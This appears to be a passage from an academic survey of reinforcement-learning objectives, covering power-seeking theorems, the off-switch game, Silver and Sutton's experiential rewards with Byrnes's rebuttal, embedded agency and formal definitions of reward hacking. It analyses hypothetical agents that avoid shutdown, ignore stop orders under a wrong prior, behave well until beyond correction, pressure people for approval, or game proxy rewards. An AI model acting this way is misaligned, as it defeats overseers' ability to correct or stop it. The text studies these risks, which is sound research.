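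The proof starts with an arrangement of rewards under which shutdown is strictly best. Swapping shutdown's reward with that of one particular state beyond the junction makes the junction strictly best. Different arrangements stay different after the swap, so the arrangements that favour shutdown can't outnumber those that favour the junction. In larger environments, the theorem compares the long-run behaviours available after each choice, described by how often the agent visits each state. It requires that relabelling states can turn every behaviour in the smaller set into one in the larger set, and that the states involved don't overlap with those of the agent's other worthwhile options.

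Turner and colleagues define a state's power as the average, over a range of reward functions, of the optimal value the agent can achieve from that state. They leave out the reward of the state itself and rescale the result so that it doesn't grow with the horizon. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5, the mean of one draw, and the junction has a power of 0.75, the mean of the highest of three draws. In Pac-Man, a ghost can kill the player at once, or the player can survive and go on to thousands of other outcomes. Most reward functions make it optimal to survive, even though most of them look nothing like the game's score.

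These results apply to optimal policies in finite MDPs, where the agent sees the whole state. The relabelling condition is strict, and irregular randomness in the environment can break it. The counts also depend on how the modeller describes the world. If the model distinguished four kinds of shutdown and only three other permanent states, shutdown would be the larger branch and optimal for 4/7 of independent draws. The theorem does not directly cover power over people. Turner and colleagues write that they do not yet formally understand when a policy that seeks power in their sense takes it away from other agents.

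The most serious objection is that designers don't pick reward functions at random. They try to write good ones, then watch what the agent does and discard those that lead to bad behaviour. So a proof that 3/4 of arrangements favour avoiding shutdown doesn't mean a particular company's reward has a 3/4 chance of doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that designers supply this extra information, and reply that a reward without bad incentives may still be hard to specify, which is plausible but doesn't follow from their theorem.

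### Agents that are not optimal

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) shows that the assumption of optimality is unnecessary and replaces it with a weaker condition, retargetability. A decision procedure takes settings, such as a reward function, as input. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if, whenever it chooses from the first set, some rearrangement of its settings would make it choose from the second.

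The main example is a simplified Pac-Man with three endings: death, a cherry or an apple. Utilities of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to these endings in six ways. A program that picks the ending with the highest utility dies in two of the six cases and survives in four. A program can show the same pattern without maximising anything. For example, a program that reads a number from 1 to 6 and dies only if the number is 1 survives under five of its six settings. A program that always chooses death, whatever its settings, isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

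The theorem also gives a minimum ratio. Suppose each setting that leads to the smaller set can be rearranged in n ways to lead to the larger set, and all the rearranged settings are different. Then at least n times as many settings lead to the larger set as to the smaller one. For the utility-maximising Pac-Man, n is 2.

Looking ahead makes a large difference to what an agent chooses. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has five possible opening moves. Suppose all except climbing down the ladder are fatal. An agent that considers only the reward for the opening move will choose a fatal one under most reward functions, because there are more of them. An agent that chooses among possible final screens will usually climb down, because it can reach almost all of those screens only by staying alive.

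Turner and Tadepalli use the same game to argue that better learning algorithms are more retargetable. DQN, a widely used algorithm from 2015, never gets out of the first room, so rewards in other rooms can't affect what it learns, and no rearrangement of the rewards would make it leave. An algorithm that explores the whole level can learn to go wherever the reward is. If this holds generally, the tendency to keep options open would appear only once training works well enough, which fits Russell's claim that the danger grows with capability. It would also mean that good behaviour in weak agents is poor evidence of how strong agents will behave. Turner and Tadepalli present this extension to real-world systems as speculation.

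Their theorem still counts settings and doesn't establish which ones designers will choose, so the objection about random rewards remains. They also note that a trained agent may not pursue the reward function used to train it. The results make Russell's worry more credible, since resistance to shutdown requires neither human instincts nor perfect optimisation, but they don't show that any particular system will resist.

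### A reward that only the human knows

Russell's remedy is to make the machine pursue human preferences while being uncertain what they are. He formalises this as an assistance game, which he and three colleagues introduced in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, a human and a robot act in the same environment. At each step they share a reward

r(s, a_H, a_R; θ),

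where a_H is the human's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ stands for the human's preferences. The human knows θ. The robot starts with a prior probability distribution over its possible values and updates it by Bayes' rule as it watches what the human does and says. Both choose their actions to maximise the expected sum of the same reward.

If the human's way of acting is fixed, the robot faces a POMDP whose hidden state includes θ, and becomes a dual controller in Feldbaum's sense. But the human may adapt to the robot, for instance by demonstrating a task slowly so that the robot can follow. This adaptation distinguishes assistance games from ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, in which an observer infers a reward from the behaviour of someone who ignores the observer.

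Uncertainty about the reward matters when the robot can still receive evidence about the true reward. If the robot averages over the possible rewards in advance and maximises the result, it loses the chance to act differently once it learns more. The pump's operator would pay for an inspection because the result could likewise change what the operator does. Russell agrees that averaging works if the robot can never learn more.

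By this measure, ordinary reinforcement learning from human feedback is still close to the standard model, because it trains the policy to maximise the reward model's score as if that were the true reward, without accounting for any remaining uncertainty about what people want.

Russell lists several results about robots that solve assistance games. Under certain assumptions about its prior, such a robot can't be worse for the human than having no robot. It tends to leave things alone when it doesn't know whether the human values them. Even if it knows nothing about the human's preferences, it will take actions that increase the human's options. The best-known result concerns the off switch.

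### The off-switch game

A robot is considering an action whose value to the human is +10 with probability 0.6 and −8 with probability 0.4. It has three choices:

- It can take the action at once, which is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 8 = 2.8 on average.
- It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
- It can propose the action and wait. The human then either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

If the human knows the action's true value and never makes a mistake, the action goes ahead only when it is worth +10, so waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. This is 3.2 more than acting at once, and the difference equals the expected harm the human prevents, 0.4 × 8. The robot leaves its off switch alone because the human's decision to use it is evidence about the reward the robot is trying to maximise.

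This holds for any probabilities and values. If the human makes no mistakes, waiting gives the expected value of max(u, 0), where u is the action's value to the human. This is never lower than 0 or the expected value of u. But a robot that is already certain that the action is good gains nothing by waiting.

Now suppose the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whichever way the truth lies. Waiting is then worth

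0.6 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.4 × e × 8 = 6 − 9.2e,

which exceeds 2.8 as long as e is below 3.2/9.2, or about 35%. The margin shrinks quickly as the robot becomes more confident:

| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a faultless human | Waiting is better if the human errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2.8 | 6.0 | 35% of the time |
| 0.80 | 6.4 | 8.0 | 17% |
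| 0.90 | 8.2 | 9.0 | 8% |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 0.8% |
| 1.00 | 10.0 | 10.0 | Never |

Whether this is a flaw depends on whether the robot's confidence is justified. A driverless car carrying a small child shouldn't stop on a motorway just because the child has pressed a button. But a robot that learns about its user's preferences will become more confident over time and may eventually stop deferring to an ordinary, fallible person, so the game doesn't guarantee that it will always accept being switched off.

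### When the prior is wrong

In 2018 Ryan Carey objected that the incentive to obey a shutdown command also depends on the designer setting up the robot's uncertainty correctly. If the designer gets the prior or the list of possible rewards wrong, the incentive may disappear, and that is when people most need the off switch.

Suppose the action is in fact harmful, but through a programming error the robot starts out 99% sure that it is good. The robot also assumes, correctly, that the human errs 10% of the time. According to the table, it will act without asking. If the human orders it to stop anyway, Bayes' rule gives

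0.99 × 0.1 / (0.99 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 0.9) = 0.92.

The robot still puts the chance that the action is good at 92%, which makes the action worth 8.5. It therefore treats the order as a mistake and carries on. With the original prior of 60%, the same order would have reduced the probability to 14%, and the robot would have stopped.

Leaving out something people care about is worse. Suppose a cleaning robot's designers assume that every customer wants either speed or thoroughness, and forget that customers also want their carpets undamaged. Under both candidate rewards, bleaching the carpet is a good way to clean it. Neither reward gives a rational customer a reason to tell the robot to stop, so the robot can only attribute the order to human error. Repeating the order makes no difference, because Bayes' rule can't raise a probability of zero.

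Russell allows for this in stating the results, since he requires assumptions about the prior's bias and its support, the set of rewards with probability above zero. The natural response is to use a very broad prior, but the designer then has to foresee every kind of thing that people might care about, which is close to the problem that made fixed objectives unattractive. This is still easier than specifying a fixed objective, because the designer only has to include the true reward among the possibilities, not identify it. Carey preferred systems that would obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions, such as that one small, verified component works correctly.

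The robot also needs a model of how people's preferences lead to their behaviour. Russell gives the example of a chess player who makes a losing move, which a robot that assumed perfect rationality would take as a sign that the player wanted to lose. To interpret the move correctly, the robot must know something about the limits of human thinking. Other open problems he lists include how to weigh the preferences of different people. Preferences also change over time, so a robot might gradually influence people towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

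### When the robot knows things the human doesn't

The original off-switch game assumes that the human can tell whether the action is good. In 2024 a group that included Russell dropped this assumption in a partially observable off-switch game, where the robot and the human may each know things the other doesn't. They found that even a robot assisting a perfectly rational human sometimes does best by avoiding the off switch.

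A small example shows how this can happen. A robot wants to install a software update. It knows whether the update is A or B, but not whether the computer is new or old. The human knows the computer's age, but sees only that an update is waiting. All four combinations are equally likely, and the update has these values for the human:

| | New computer | Old computer |
|---|---|---|
| Update A | +10 | −2 |
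| Update B | −8 | +10 |

If the robot always asks, the human can't tell which update is waiting. Approval has an average payoff of 1 on a new computer and 4 on an old one, so a rational human always says yes. The overall average is 2.5, the same as if the robot never asked.

They can do better if the robot installs A without asking and asks only about B. A human who knows this plan can infer that a request means B, and will approve it only on an old computer. This raises the average result to 4.5. The robot sometimes installs A on an old computer, which a fully informed human would have prevented. The best plan they can follow has the robot act without asking half the time, even though the robot has the right goal and the human makes no mistakes.

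Better communication doesn't necessarily make the robot defer more. If the robot can name the update, the human can make every decision correctly and the average payoff rises to 5. If instead the human can tell the robot how old the computer is, the robot can also reach 5, without leaving any decision to the human. The 2024 analysis found that more communication never lowers the best achievable payoff, but that a limited amount can make the robot defer less often. An assistance game rewards deference only where it raises the expected return, so people who want to keep control for its own sake need some other reason for the robot to defer.

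### Adjusting the reward from experience

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025), David Silver and Richard Sutton, two of the four researchers who argued that reward is enough, propose another way to avoid a fixed objective. They expect the next generation of AI agents to learn mainly by acting in the world over months or years, and they think people's judgements are a poor source of reward for such agents. If an expert scores a health assistant's advice before anyone has followed it, the assistant can't discover advice that works better than the expert expects. They therefore want rewards based on measured consequences, such as heart rates, exam results or carbon dioxide levels.

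No single measurement captures what a user wants, so they suggest that a neural network should combine them. A user might ask to get fitter, and the network would return a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps taken. The user would also say from time to time how satisfied they were, and this feedback would adjust the network. Silver and Sutton describe the result as optimisation on two levels. In symbols, if φ stands for the adjustable parameters of the reward, the system looks for

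the φ that maximises F(π_φ), where π_φ maximises E[Σ γ^t r_φ(s_t, a_t)],

and F is the user's feedback on the resulting behaviour. A small amount of human feedback could then guide a large amount of independent learning.

They apply the idea to a thought experiment in which a machine told to make paperclips uses up all the Earth's resources. In their system, signs of human concern would change the reward before this happened. They compare this to the way people set goals for one another and revise the goals when someone games them, and they concede that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". They also accept that agents pursuing long-term goals on their own leave people fewer chances to intervene.

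Silver and Sutton agree with Russell that designers shouldn't expect to get the reward right the first time. In Russell's scheme, however, the robot is uncertain about the objective, so it has a reason to accept correction. In Silver and Sutton's two-level scheme, the agent maximises whatever the current reward is, and correction comes from outside the agent.

### Byrnes's objection

Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of reinforcement learning agents, replied within weeks in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He also expects powerful AI to come from such agents, but thinks the proposal for controlling them would fail. He begins with ways an agent could score well on the suggested measurements without achieving what the user wants. An agent rewarded for the steps on a user's fitness tracker could attach the tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded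 for exam results could bribe or threaten the examiner.

Silver and Sutton could reply that users would complain and the reward would change. Byrnes agrees that this is how researchers handle such problems today. They train an agent, watch it and, if it misbehaves, switch it off and change the reward or the training environment. He expects this to work until agents plan well enough to anticipate the correction and prevent it, perhaps by behaving well until nobody can stop them.

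The discount factor γ affects how much such an agent would lose by being corrected. Suppose the agent earns 10 per step under its current reward, and a correction from the next step onwards would lead to behaviour worth only 2 per step by the same measure. If the agent foresees the correction and judges its whole future by the current reward, it expects to lose 8γ/(1 − γ). This is 8 at γ = 0.5 and 72 at γ = 0.9, so an agent that gives more weight to future reward would go to greater lengths to prevent the correction. An agent with γ = 0 would have no reason to resist. Byrnes considers a short horizon as a remedy and grants that it might help, but points out that it would give up the long-term planning that Silver and Sutton want.

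Byrnes also doubts that having many rewards to choose from is an advantage. Suppose the reward combines 100 measurements and feedback sets their weights. If every combination would lead a capable agent to behave dangerously, a clever method of choosing among them doesn't help. The argument is valid, but its premise is very strong because it covers every combination. Byrnes's examples don't establish it, and neither do the power-seeking theorems, which concern most rewards, not all, even where their assumptions hold. Silver and Sutton's claim that trial and error can often correct a bad reward is equally untested for agents that can resist correction.

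In a footnote, Silver and Sutton offer another reading of their scheme, in which human feedback is the agent's one overall reward and the combined measurements are only a means of obtaining it. The agent would then have no reason to protect an outdated combination of measurements. Byrnes replies that the agent would instead have a reason to pressure or manipulate people into giving positive feedback.

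An assistance game treats feedback as evidence about the reward, not as the reward itself. If the robot in the off-switch game could force the human to approve its action, it would get approval whether the action was good or bad, so the approval would carry no information. The robot's probability that the action is good would stay at 0.6 and the action would still be worth 2.8, whereas an honest answer from a faultless human would raise the expected value to 6. The robot therefore gains nothing by forcing approval, provided that its model of the human treats forced approval as uninformative. If the designer's model instead treats every approval as sincere, the robot will take forced approval as evidence that the action is good, and Byrnes's objection will apply to assistance games too.

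Byrnes's argument applies to agents whose behaviour comes almost entirely from reinforcement learning, not to every current system. He thinks the friendly behaviour of today's language models is some evidence of good behaviour in general, because they acquired most of it by imitating people. He believes that some reward function and training environment would probably make a reinforcement learning agent both highly capable and compassionate, but says nobody yet knows what they are.

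## The view that the framework leaves the agent out of the world

Most proposals for choosing or learning a reward treat the agent as separate from the environment it acts on. A control problem describes the environment in detail, but the agent appears only as a policy. The maximisation covers every possible policy and ignores the time and computation needed to work out an action. For the thirty pumps that share a repair crew, an optimal policy exists, even though calculating it would take far longer than the crew has between steps.

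### Three dogmas

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, David Abel, Mark Ho and Anna Harutyunyan trace this imbalance to habits of thought. One is the environment spotlight, a focus on modelling environments rather than agents. Researchers have a standard mathematical model of an environment, the MDP, but no equally accepted model of an agent. Q-learning doesn't provide one, because it is a particular algorithm rather than a general description of agents. As a result, they argue, researchers struggle even to define the difference between model-based and model-free agents.

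Another habit is to treat learning as finding a solution. An agent that has found the optimal policy of an MDP can stop learning. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan would rather study agents that keep adapting, and they point out that Sutton and Barto's textbook already leaves room for this, since an agent can always try to increase its reward without ever reaching the maximum. The last dogma they criticise is the reward hypothesis, which they would keep as one of several ways to describe goals. They consider reinforcement learning a good candidate for a complete science of intelligent agents, once it has a proper account of the agent.

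### An agent inside its environment

Demski and Garrabrant (2019) argue more radically in *Embedded Agency* that separating the agent from its environment is itself a mistake. They compare two characters, Alexei and Emmy. Alexei plays a video game. He sees only the screen, acts only through the controller, and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives inside the world she is trying to change. She is smaller than that world, is made of the same material, and has no fixed channel for acting on it.

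Her size alone rules out a complete model. An agent with 10 bits of memory has 1,024 internal states. If the rest of its world holds only 10 bits more, the whole has about a million states, and the agent's memory can't distinguish them all. (A program can contain a copy of its own source code, so self-description isn't impossible. Keeping track of everything, including its own changing memory, is.)

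This undermines the usual guarantees for Bayesian reasoning, which assume that the agent gives the true environment a prior probability above zero. Without that assumption, Demski and Garrabrant note, the agent's predictions will still be nearly as good as those of the best hypothesis it started with. But its beliefs may oscillate forever, and there is no comparable guarantee for its actions.

More computing power doesn't necessarily help. AIXI can't be computed, but its prior covers only computable environments, so a world that contains a second AIXI may fall outside the first one's prior, as *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) explains. In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Wyeth and Hutter examined an obvious fix, which is to have the agent predict its own actions and observations as one sequence. They proved that if an adversary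 picks the actions, this agent can fail to learn an environment that merely repeats each action back. But the agent might never choose those actions itself, and a standard adjustment to its probabilities removes the failure in deterministic environments. Wyeth and Hutter view reflective AIXI, whose prior includes agents like itself, more favourably, but it still assumes unlimited computation.

The environment can also change an embedded agent. Suppose the pump's operator is a computer program, and accepting a software update earns a bonus of 5 but replaces the rule "repair if worn" with "never repair". If the pump will be working at the next step, the Bellman optimality equation values that state at 77.1, because it assumes that the agent will act optimally from then on. Under the new rule the state is worth only 61.4. After discounting, the update costs 14.1 and earns 5, yet an operator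 who relied on the equation would accept it. A modeller can correct this by adding "rule replaced" to the state, which means foreseeing everything that could alter the program. (An agent that can alter its own reward signal raises further problems.)

### The undefined term

Suppose an agent can take either a five-dollar or a ten-dollar note and cares only about money. In a control problem, the designer supplies the result of each action, including actions the agent never takes, so the agent compares $5 with $10 and takes the ten-dollar note.

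An embedded agent has instead a model of the whole world, with itself in it, and has to extract the result of each action from that model. The natural method is conditional probability:

P(receives 5 | takes 5) = P(takes 5 and receives 5) / P(takes 5).

If the agent knows its own program well enough to be certain that it will take the 10, both numbers on the right are zero, and their ratio is undefined. The transition probability p(s′ | s, a) is therefore undefined for any action a that the agent knows it won't take. The expected return of that action is then undefined too, so the agent can't compare it with the returns of other actions to find the maximum.

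A little uncertainty about the agent's action makes the term defined, but its value may not be sensible. Demski and Garrabrant imagine an agent that always goes left unless a cosmic ray damages its circuits. Suppose the left path is worth 5 and the right path 10, and a damaged agent also causes harm that subtracts 100. The expected value conditional on going right is −90, because the agent goes right only when damaged. It therefore keeps going left, although an undamaged agent would do better by going right.

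An agent that reasons by proof can end up choosing a 5 note over a 10 note. Suppose an agent looks for proofs of sentences of the form "if I take the 5, I receive x, and if I take the 10, I receive y". If it finds one with x greater than y, it takes the 5. Otherwise it takes the 10. One such sentence is "if I take the 5, I receive 5, and if I take the 10, I receive 0". If a proof of this sentence existed, the agent would find it and take the 5, which would make the first half true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an if-statement with a false condition counts as true. So if the sentence is provable, it is true, and the agent can prove this about itself. Löb's theorem (1955) states that whenever one can prove that a sentence is true if it is provable, one can prove the sentence itself. The proof therefore exists, and an agent that searches for long enough finds it and takes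 the 5.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they cheated slightly by making the 10 the default. An agent that searched for proofs about either action, from shortest to longest, and accepted the first one it found would take the 10 here. But misleading proofs can also be short, and the agent finds them first when the world is harder to predict.

Ordinary reinforcement learning avoids this problem by trying both notes. A Q-learning agent never reasons about its own program, and it soon learns through random exploration that one note is worth 5 and the other 10. However, exploration gives the wrong answer when someone else can predict the agent. A security guard that occasionally steals at random may find theft profitable, because no interviewer could have foreseen it. But if the guard adopts theft as a policy, an interviewer who can read its source code won't hire it.

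Copies of the agent cause a related difficulty. Suppose two copies of one program each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each receives 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector receives 5 and a lone cooperator 0. If the modeller treats the other copy's choice as a disturbance, with a fixed probability q of cooperation, defecting has an expected reward of 1 + 4q and cooperating 3q, so defecting is always better. If the modeller assumes that both copies must choose alike, cooperating yields 3 and defecting 1. The control framework can represent either assumption but provides no basis for choosing between them.

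Demski and Garrabrant argue that nobody has a general account of how an agent could separate itself from the rest of the world from inside. They grant that the right answer is easy to write down from outside, where the designer has already made that separation, and they don't predict that real machines will take the five dollars. The missing account matters little for a refinery controller, since nothing in the refinery predicts or copies it, but it matters more for software that can read its own code or deal with copies of itself.

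### A world larger than the agent

Khurram Javed and Richard Sutton's big world hypothesis holds that in many decision problems "the agent is orders of magnitude smaller than the environment" (quoted in *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, 2025). Javed argued in a talk, summarised in Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023), that such an agent can't represent the optimal policy even with unlimited data. *The Need for a Big World Simulator* (Kumar, Lewandowski and colleagues, 2024) adds that a small agent must be designed to take in, keep and discard the right information.

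Suppose the weather alternates between 100 wet days and 100 dry ones. An agent that can count to 100 can learn the pattern, predict every day correctly and stop learning. An agent that can remember only one day can't represent the pattern. If it settles on predicting "wet", it will be right half the time. If it always predicts that tomorrow will be like today, it will be right 99% of the time, but its prediction will keep changing.

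Javed and Sutton argue that the hypothesis will still hold as computers get faster, because the world grows more complex as computing power grows. A trading program with a better computer, for instance, faces rivals that have better computers too. *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* contrasts this with the platonic representation hypothesis of 2024, which holds that as models grow larger and must solve more tasks, fewer solutions remain open to them. If the models converge on the process that generates reality, an agent trained in a good enough simulator could work in the real world without further learning.

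The dispute depends on whether an agent's memory grows faster than the complexity of its problem. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) proves that when it does, the best performance a decision maker with limited memory can achieve eventually improves. When memory grows no faster than complexity, that performance eventually gets worse under an additional assumption, even though the decision maker has more memory than before. The theorem doesn't establish which case describes real AI systems, which is an empirical question.

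Abel, Precup and colleagues (2023), in *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning*, define precisely what it means never to stop learning. They show that any agent can be described as switching between simpler agents, which they call a basis. A problem is continual if all the best available agents keep switching for ever. With the basis "always predict wet" and "always predict dry", the one-day agent switches every 100 days for ever. But if the basis contains the rule "predict today's weather", the same agent never switches.

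Convergence also needs a new definition for such agents. *On the Convergence of Bounded Agents* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2023) offers two. Under the first, an agent has converged when the number of internal states needed to describe its future behaviour can't fall any further. The one-day agent has therefore converged from the start, although its predictions keep changing. Under the second, an agent has converged when its performance changes only if its internal state does.

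### Whether agency depends on the observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, extend this kind of relativity to agency. They start from a common definition in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that each of these four conditions holds only relative to choices an observer makes, which they call a reference frame.

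An observer may draw the boundary of a person holding a stick with or without the stick. In a learning program, the observer may count the whole neural network as the agent or only its last few layers, and the optimal policy can depend on that choice. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which variables the observer puts into a causal model. An observer can describe even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees as having that temperature as its goal. A reward of zero everywhere makes any behaviour optimal, so behaviour alone can't identify the reward. The weather example illustrates the same point about adaptation. The control theorist Lotfi Zadeh argued in 1963 that every system is adaptive to something, so one should ask what it adapts to.

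The argument is philosophical, and Abel and colleagues leave a formal proof to later work. The argument also doesn't imply that all frames are equally good. Physicists can measure speed even though it depends on a frame of reference. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed treating a system as an agent when this is useful, and a frame that predicts behaviour well with few assumptions has an advantage over one in which a rock wants to roll downhill. Frame-dependence is mostly harmless for a designer, because writing down a control problem already means choosing a boundary and a reward. But someone studying a finished system can't use the control framework to determine whether it is an agent, or what it wants, until they have made those choices themselves.

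### How far the framework can stretch

Much of this fits into control theory with modest changes. A designer can restrict the maximisation to policies the agent can carry out. Abel, Precup and colleagues define the reinforcement learning problem this way, as choosing the best agent from an available set. The best bounded agent is then well defined, and it may be one that never stops adapting.

Under this restriction, the best policy can depend on the starting state. Suppose wear is invisible and the pump's operator remembers nothing, so all it can do is repair with some fixed probability at each step. Repairing a working pump costs 5 and leaves it working. If the pump starts out working, the best probability is about 3%, with an expected return of 61.8. If it starts out worn, the best is about 11%, with an expected return of 44.8. An operator that can see the wear has one policy that is best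 from both states, but this operator does not, so the Bellman optimality equation no longer identifies the best policy. The search for that policy also takes place outside the agent and uses none of the agent's resources.

Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *The World Is Bigger!*, object that limits imposed by hand are arbitrary and hard to measure. They instead derive a limit from the agent's being embedded in its world. Their example is Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. The grid can simulate any computer, so it can contain an agent as a finite patch of cells, and the size of the patch limits what the agent can do. They prove that if all outside influences reach the patch through its input cells, the agent is equivalent to a policy acting in a POMDP with infinitely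 many states. This restores the control problem for an embedded agent, but only by assuming the well-defined channel that Demski and Garrabrant say such agents lack.

Lewandowski and colleagues also prove that an agent that stops learning is suboptimal when its objective is what they call interactivity. In practice, they measure interactivity by how much continued learning improves the agent's predictions of its own future experience. An agent that stops learning scores zero by construction, so the theorem doesn't show that maximising an ordinary reward requires endless learning.

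Another option is to charge the agent for computation. Suppose the operator of a worn pump starts value iteration from zero and pays for each sweep. After two sweeps, the operator would choose to run the pump for ever, which is worth 40. After a third, the operator would choose repair, which is worth 64.4. Three sweeps are worthwhile if each costs less than about 8.1. This captures the trade-off between thinking and acting, but the operator can't know what the third sweep is worth without already knowing its result. Deciding how long to think is another decision problem, and solving it also takes computation.

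Control engineers can fairly say that they never assumed an unchanging world. Adaptive controllers keep updating their estimates, and Feldbaum's theory allowed for drift. Suppose a pump's chance of wearing doubles from 0.2 to 0.4 after 1,000 observations. After 20 more observations, an operator who weights all the data equally will have an estimate of 0.204 on average. An operator who moves the estimate a tenth of the way towards each new observation will have reached 0.376 on average. The drawback of the second method, as with a fixed step size in Q-learning, is that the estimate never settles.

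A drifting quantity can also be modelled as a hidden part of the state, which turns the problem into a POMDP. The optimal policy is then a fixed function of the whole history, yet it never stops adapting, so continual learning doesn't by itself contradict the control framework. But the designer must specify in advance what can drift and how fast, and a small agent may be unable to store the resulting policy. Adaptive control also usually assumes that the controlled system can't change the adaptation rule, an assumption that failed when the pump's operator accepted the software update.

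## What happens when an imperfect reward is maximised

The true reward expresses what the designer wants. A designer who can't write it down has to give the agent a proxy reward instead. Reward hacking occurs when an agent scores highly on the proxy reward but poorly on the true reward. In 2016, for example, an agent playing a boat-racing game steered in circles to collect power-ups instead of following the track. Ĵ(π) is the expected proxy return of a policy π, and J(π) is its expected true return. Training raises Ĵ, and the designer needs to know how it affects J.

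### When a proxy can't be hacked

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the strictest answer. They call a proxy hackable if there are two policies π and π′ for which

Ĵ(π) < Ĵ(π′) and J(π) > J(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ increases the proxy reward but decreases the true reward. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable, and improving it never decreases the true reward. The definition ignores whether training would lead from π to π′, because nobody can reliably predict the path that training takes.

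"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, where each clean room is worth 1 to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable. If one set of rooms scores higher than another on this proxy, it does so by at least 1, and the kitchen is worth only 1, so the higher-scoring set is never worth less to the owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because it ranks the attic alone above the other two rooms together, which are worth more to the owner.

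Even the unhackable proxy becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the attic with probability 0.5, and nothing else, scores 0.5 by both rewards. Cleaning the kitchen for certain scores 0 by the proxy and 1 by the true reward. Switching from the second policy to the first therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward. Skalse and colleagues proved that, over the set of all stochastic policies, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards is constant.

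An expected return is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state, with the rewards as weights. If a policy gives every action some probability, the small changes to it that raise the true return all lie on one side of a plane, and those that raise the proxy return all lie on one side of another. Unless the two planes and the two sides are the same, some changes raise the proxy return and lower the true one. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal by the proxy doesn't avoid the problem. With a finite set of policies, useful unhackable proxies exist, but the designer has to know a good deal about the true reward to find one.

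This standard is strict, since a single harmful move fails it, however small the harm. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses a looser definition, which Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues proposed in 2024. The definition requires a reference policy, such as the agent's behaviour before training, and considers only proxies that correlate with the true reward under that policy. Hacking occurs when the policy with the highest proxy return has a lower true return than the reference policy. If the robot cleaned each room one day in ten before training, rewarding it for the attic alone would not lead to hacking in this sense, because the owner gains from having one room that is always clean.

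### Features left out of the reward

Neither definition limits how bad the result can be. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies this problem using a model in which people care about several attributes of the world, these attributes compete for limited resources, and the reward depends on only some of them.

One example is a recommendation system whose designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The true utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 1 and the other two at 7, for a total of 16. The reward counts only revenue and engagement, so the system gradually shifts resources towards them. The total first rises to 20, when all four attributes equal 5, so a designer who checked the results early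 would see only improvement. It then falls to 14.1 as revenue and engagement approach 7.07 and the other two approach zero.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimisation converges, every attribute omitted from the reward ends at its lowest possible value, because otherwise the system could still lower it to increase a rewarded attribute. This may be harmless if the lowest value isn't very bad. Their main theorem gives the condition under which the loss has no limit.

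Suppose a factory trades output x against air quality y, both start at 0, and the true utility is x + y. If giving up one unit of air quality always adds one unit of output, utility never changes, however bad the air becomes. Now suppose instead that the feasible combinations satisfy e^x + e^y ≤ 2. Letting air quality fall to −5 raises output to only 0.69 and lowers utility to −4.3. At −10, output is still 0.69 and utility is −9.3. Output has almost stopped rising, but utility keeps falling with air quality. The theorem covers every incomplete reward of this kind. For any given level, utility ends up below it if the lowest possible value of an omitted attribute is low enough. This holds if and only if the feasible states above each level of utility form a bounded set.

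The model assumes that the agent can always give up more of an omitted attribute without losing any of the rewarded ones. This isn't true of many things people care about. A factory needs healthy staff, for example, so a reward for output alone would still protect their health up to a point. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that a designer who keeps updating the reward as the world changes can do better, at least in theory.

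### Means mistaken for ends

A reward can include everything that matters and still fail because one of its numbers is slightly wrong. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) gives an example with three states. The agent starts in a common state, where the reward is 0 and each attempt to leave has a small probability of success. It then reaches an intermediate state with a reward of −1, where it can stay or move on to the goal. The goal has a large reward, and the agent returns from there to the common state.

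Suppose the chance of leaving the common state is 0.01 per step and the reward at the goal is 100. A full cycle takes 102 steps on average and earns 99, or about 0.97 per step. Suppose also that the proxy gives the intermediate state a reward of 1 instead of −1, because reaching it is usually a sign of progress. Under the proxy, staying there forever earns 1 per step, while completing cycles earns 101/102, or about 0.99. The agent therefore stays. An error of 2, small compared with the goal's reward of 100, has reduced its true average reward from the highest possible, about 0.97 per step, to the lowest, −1.

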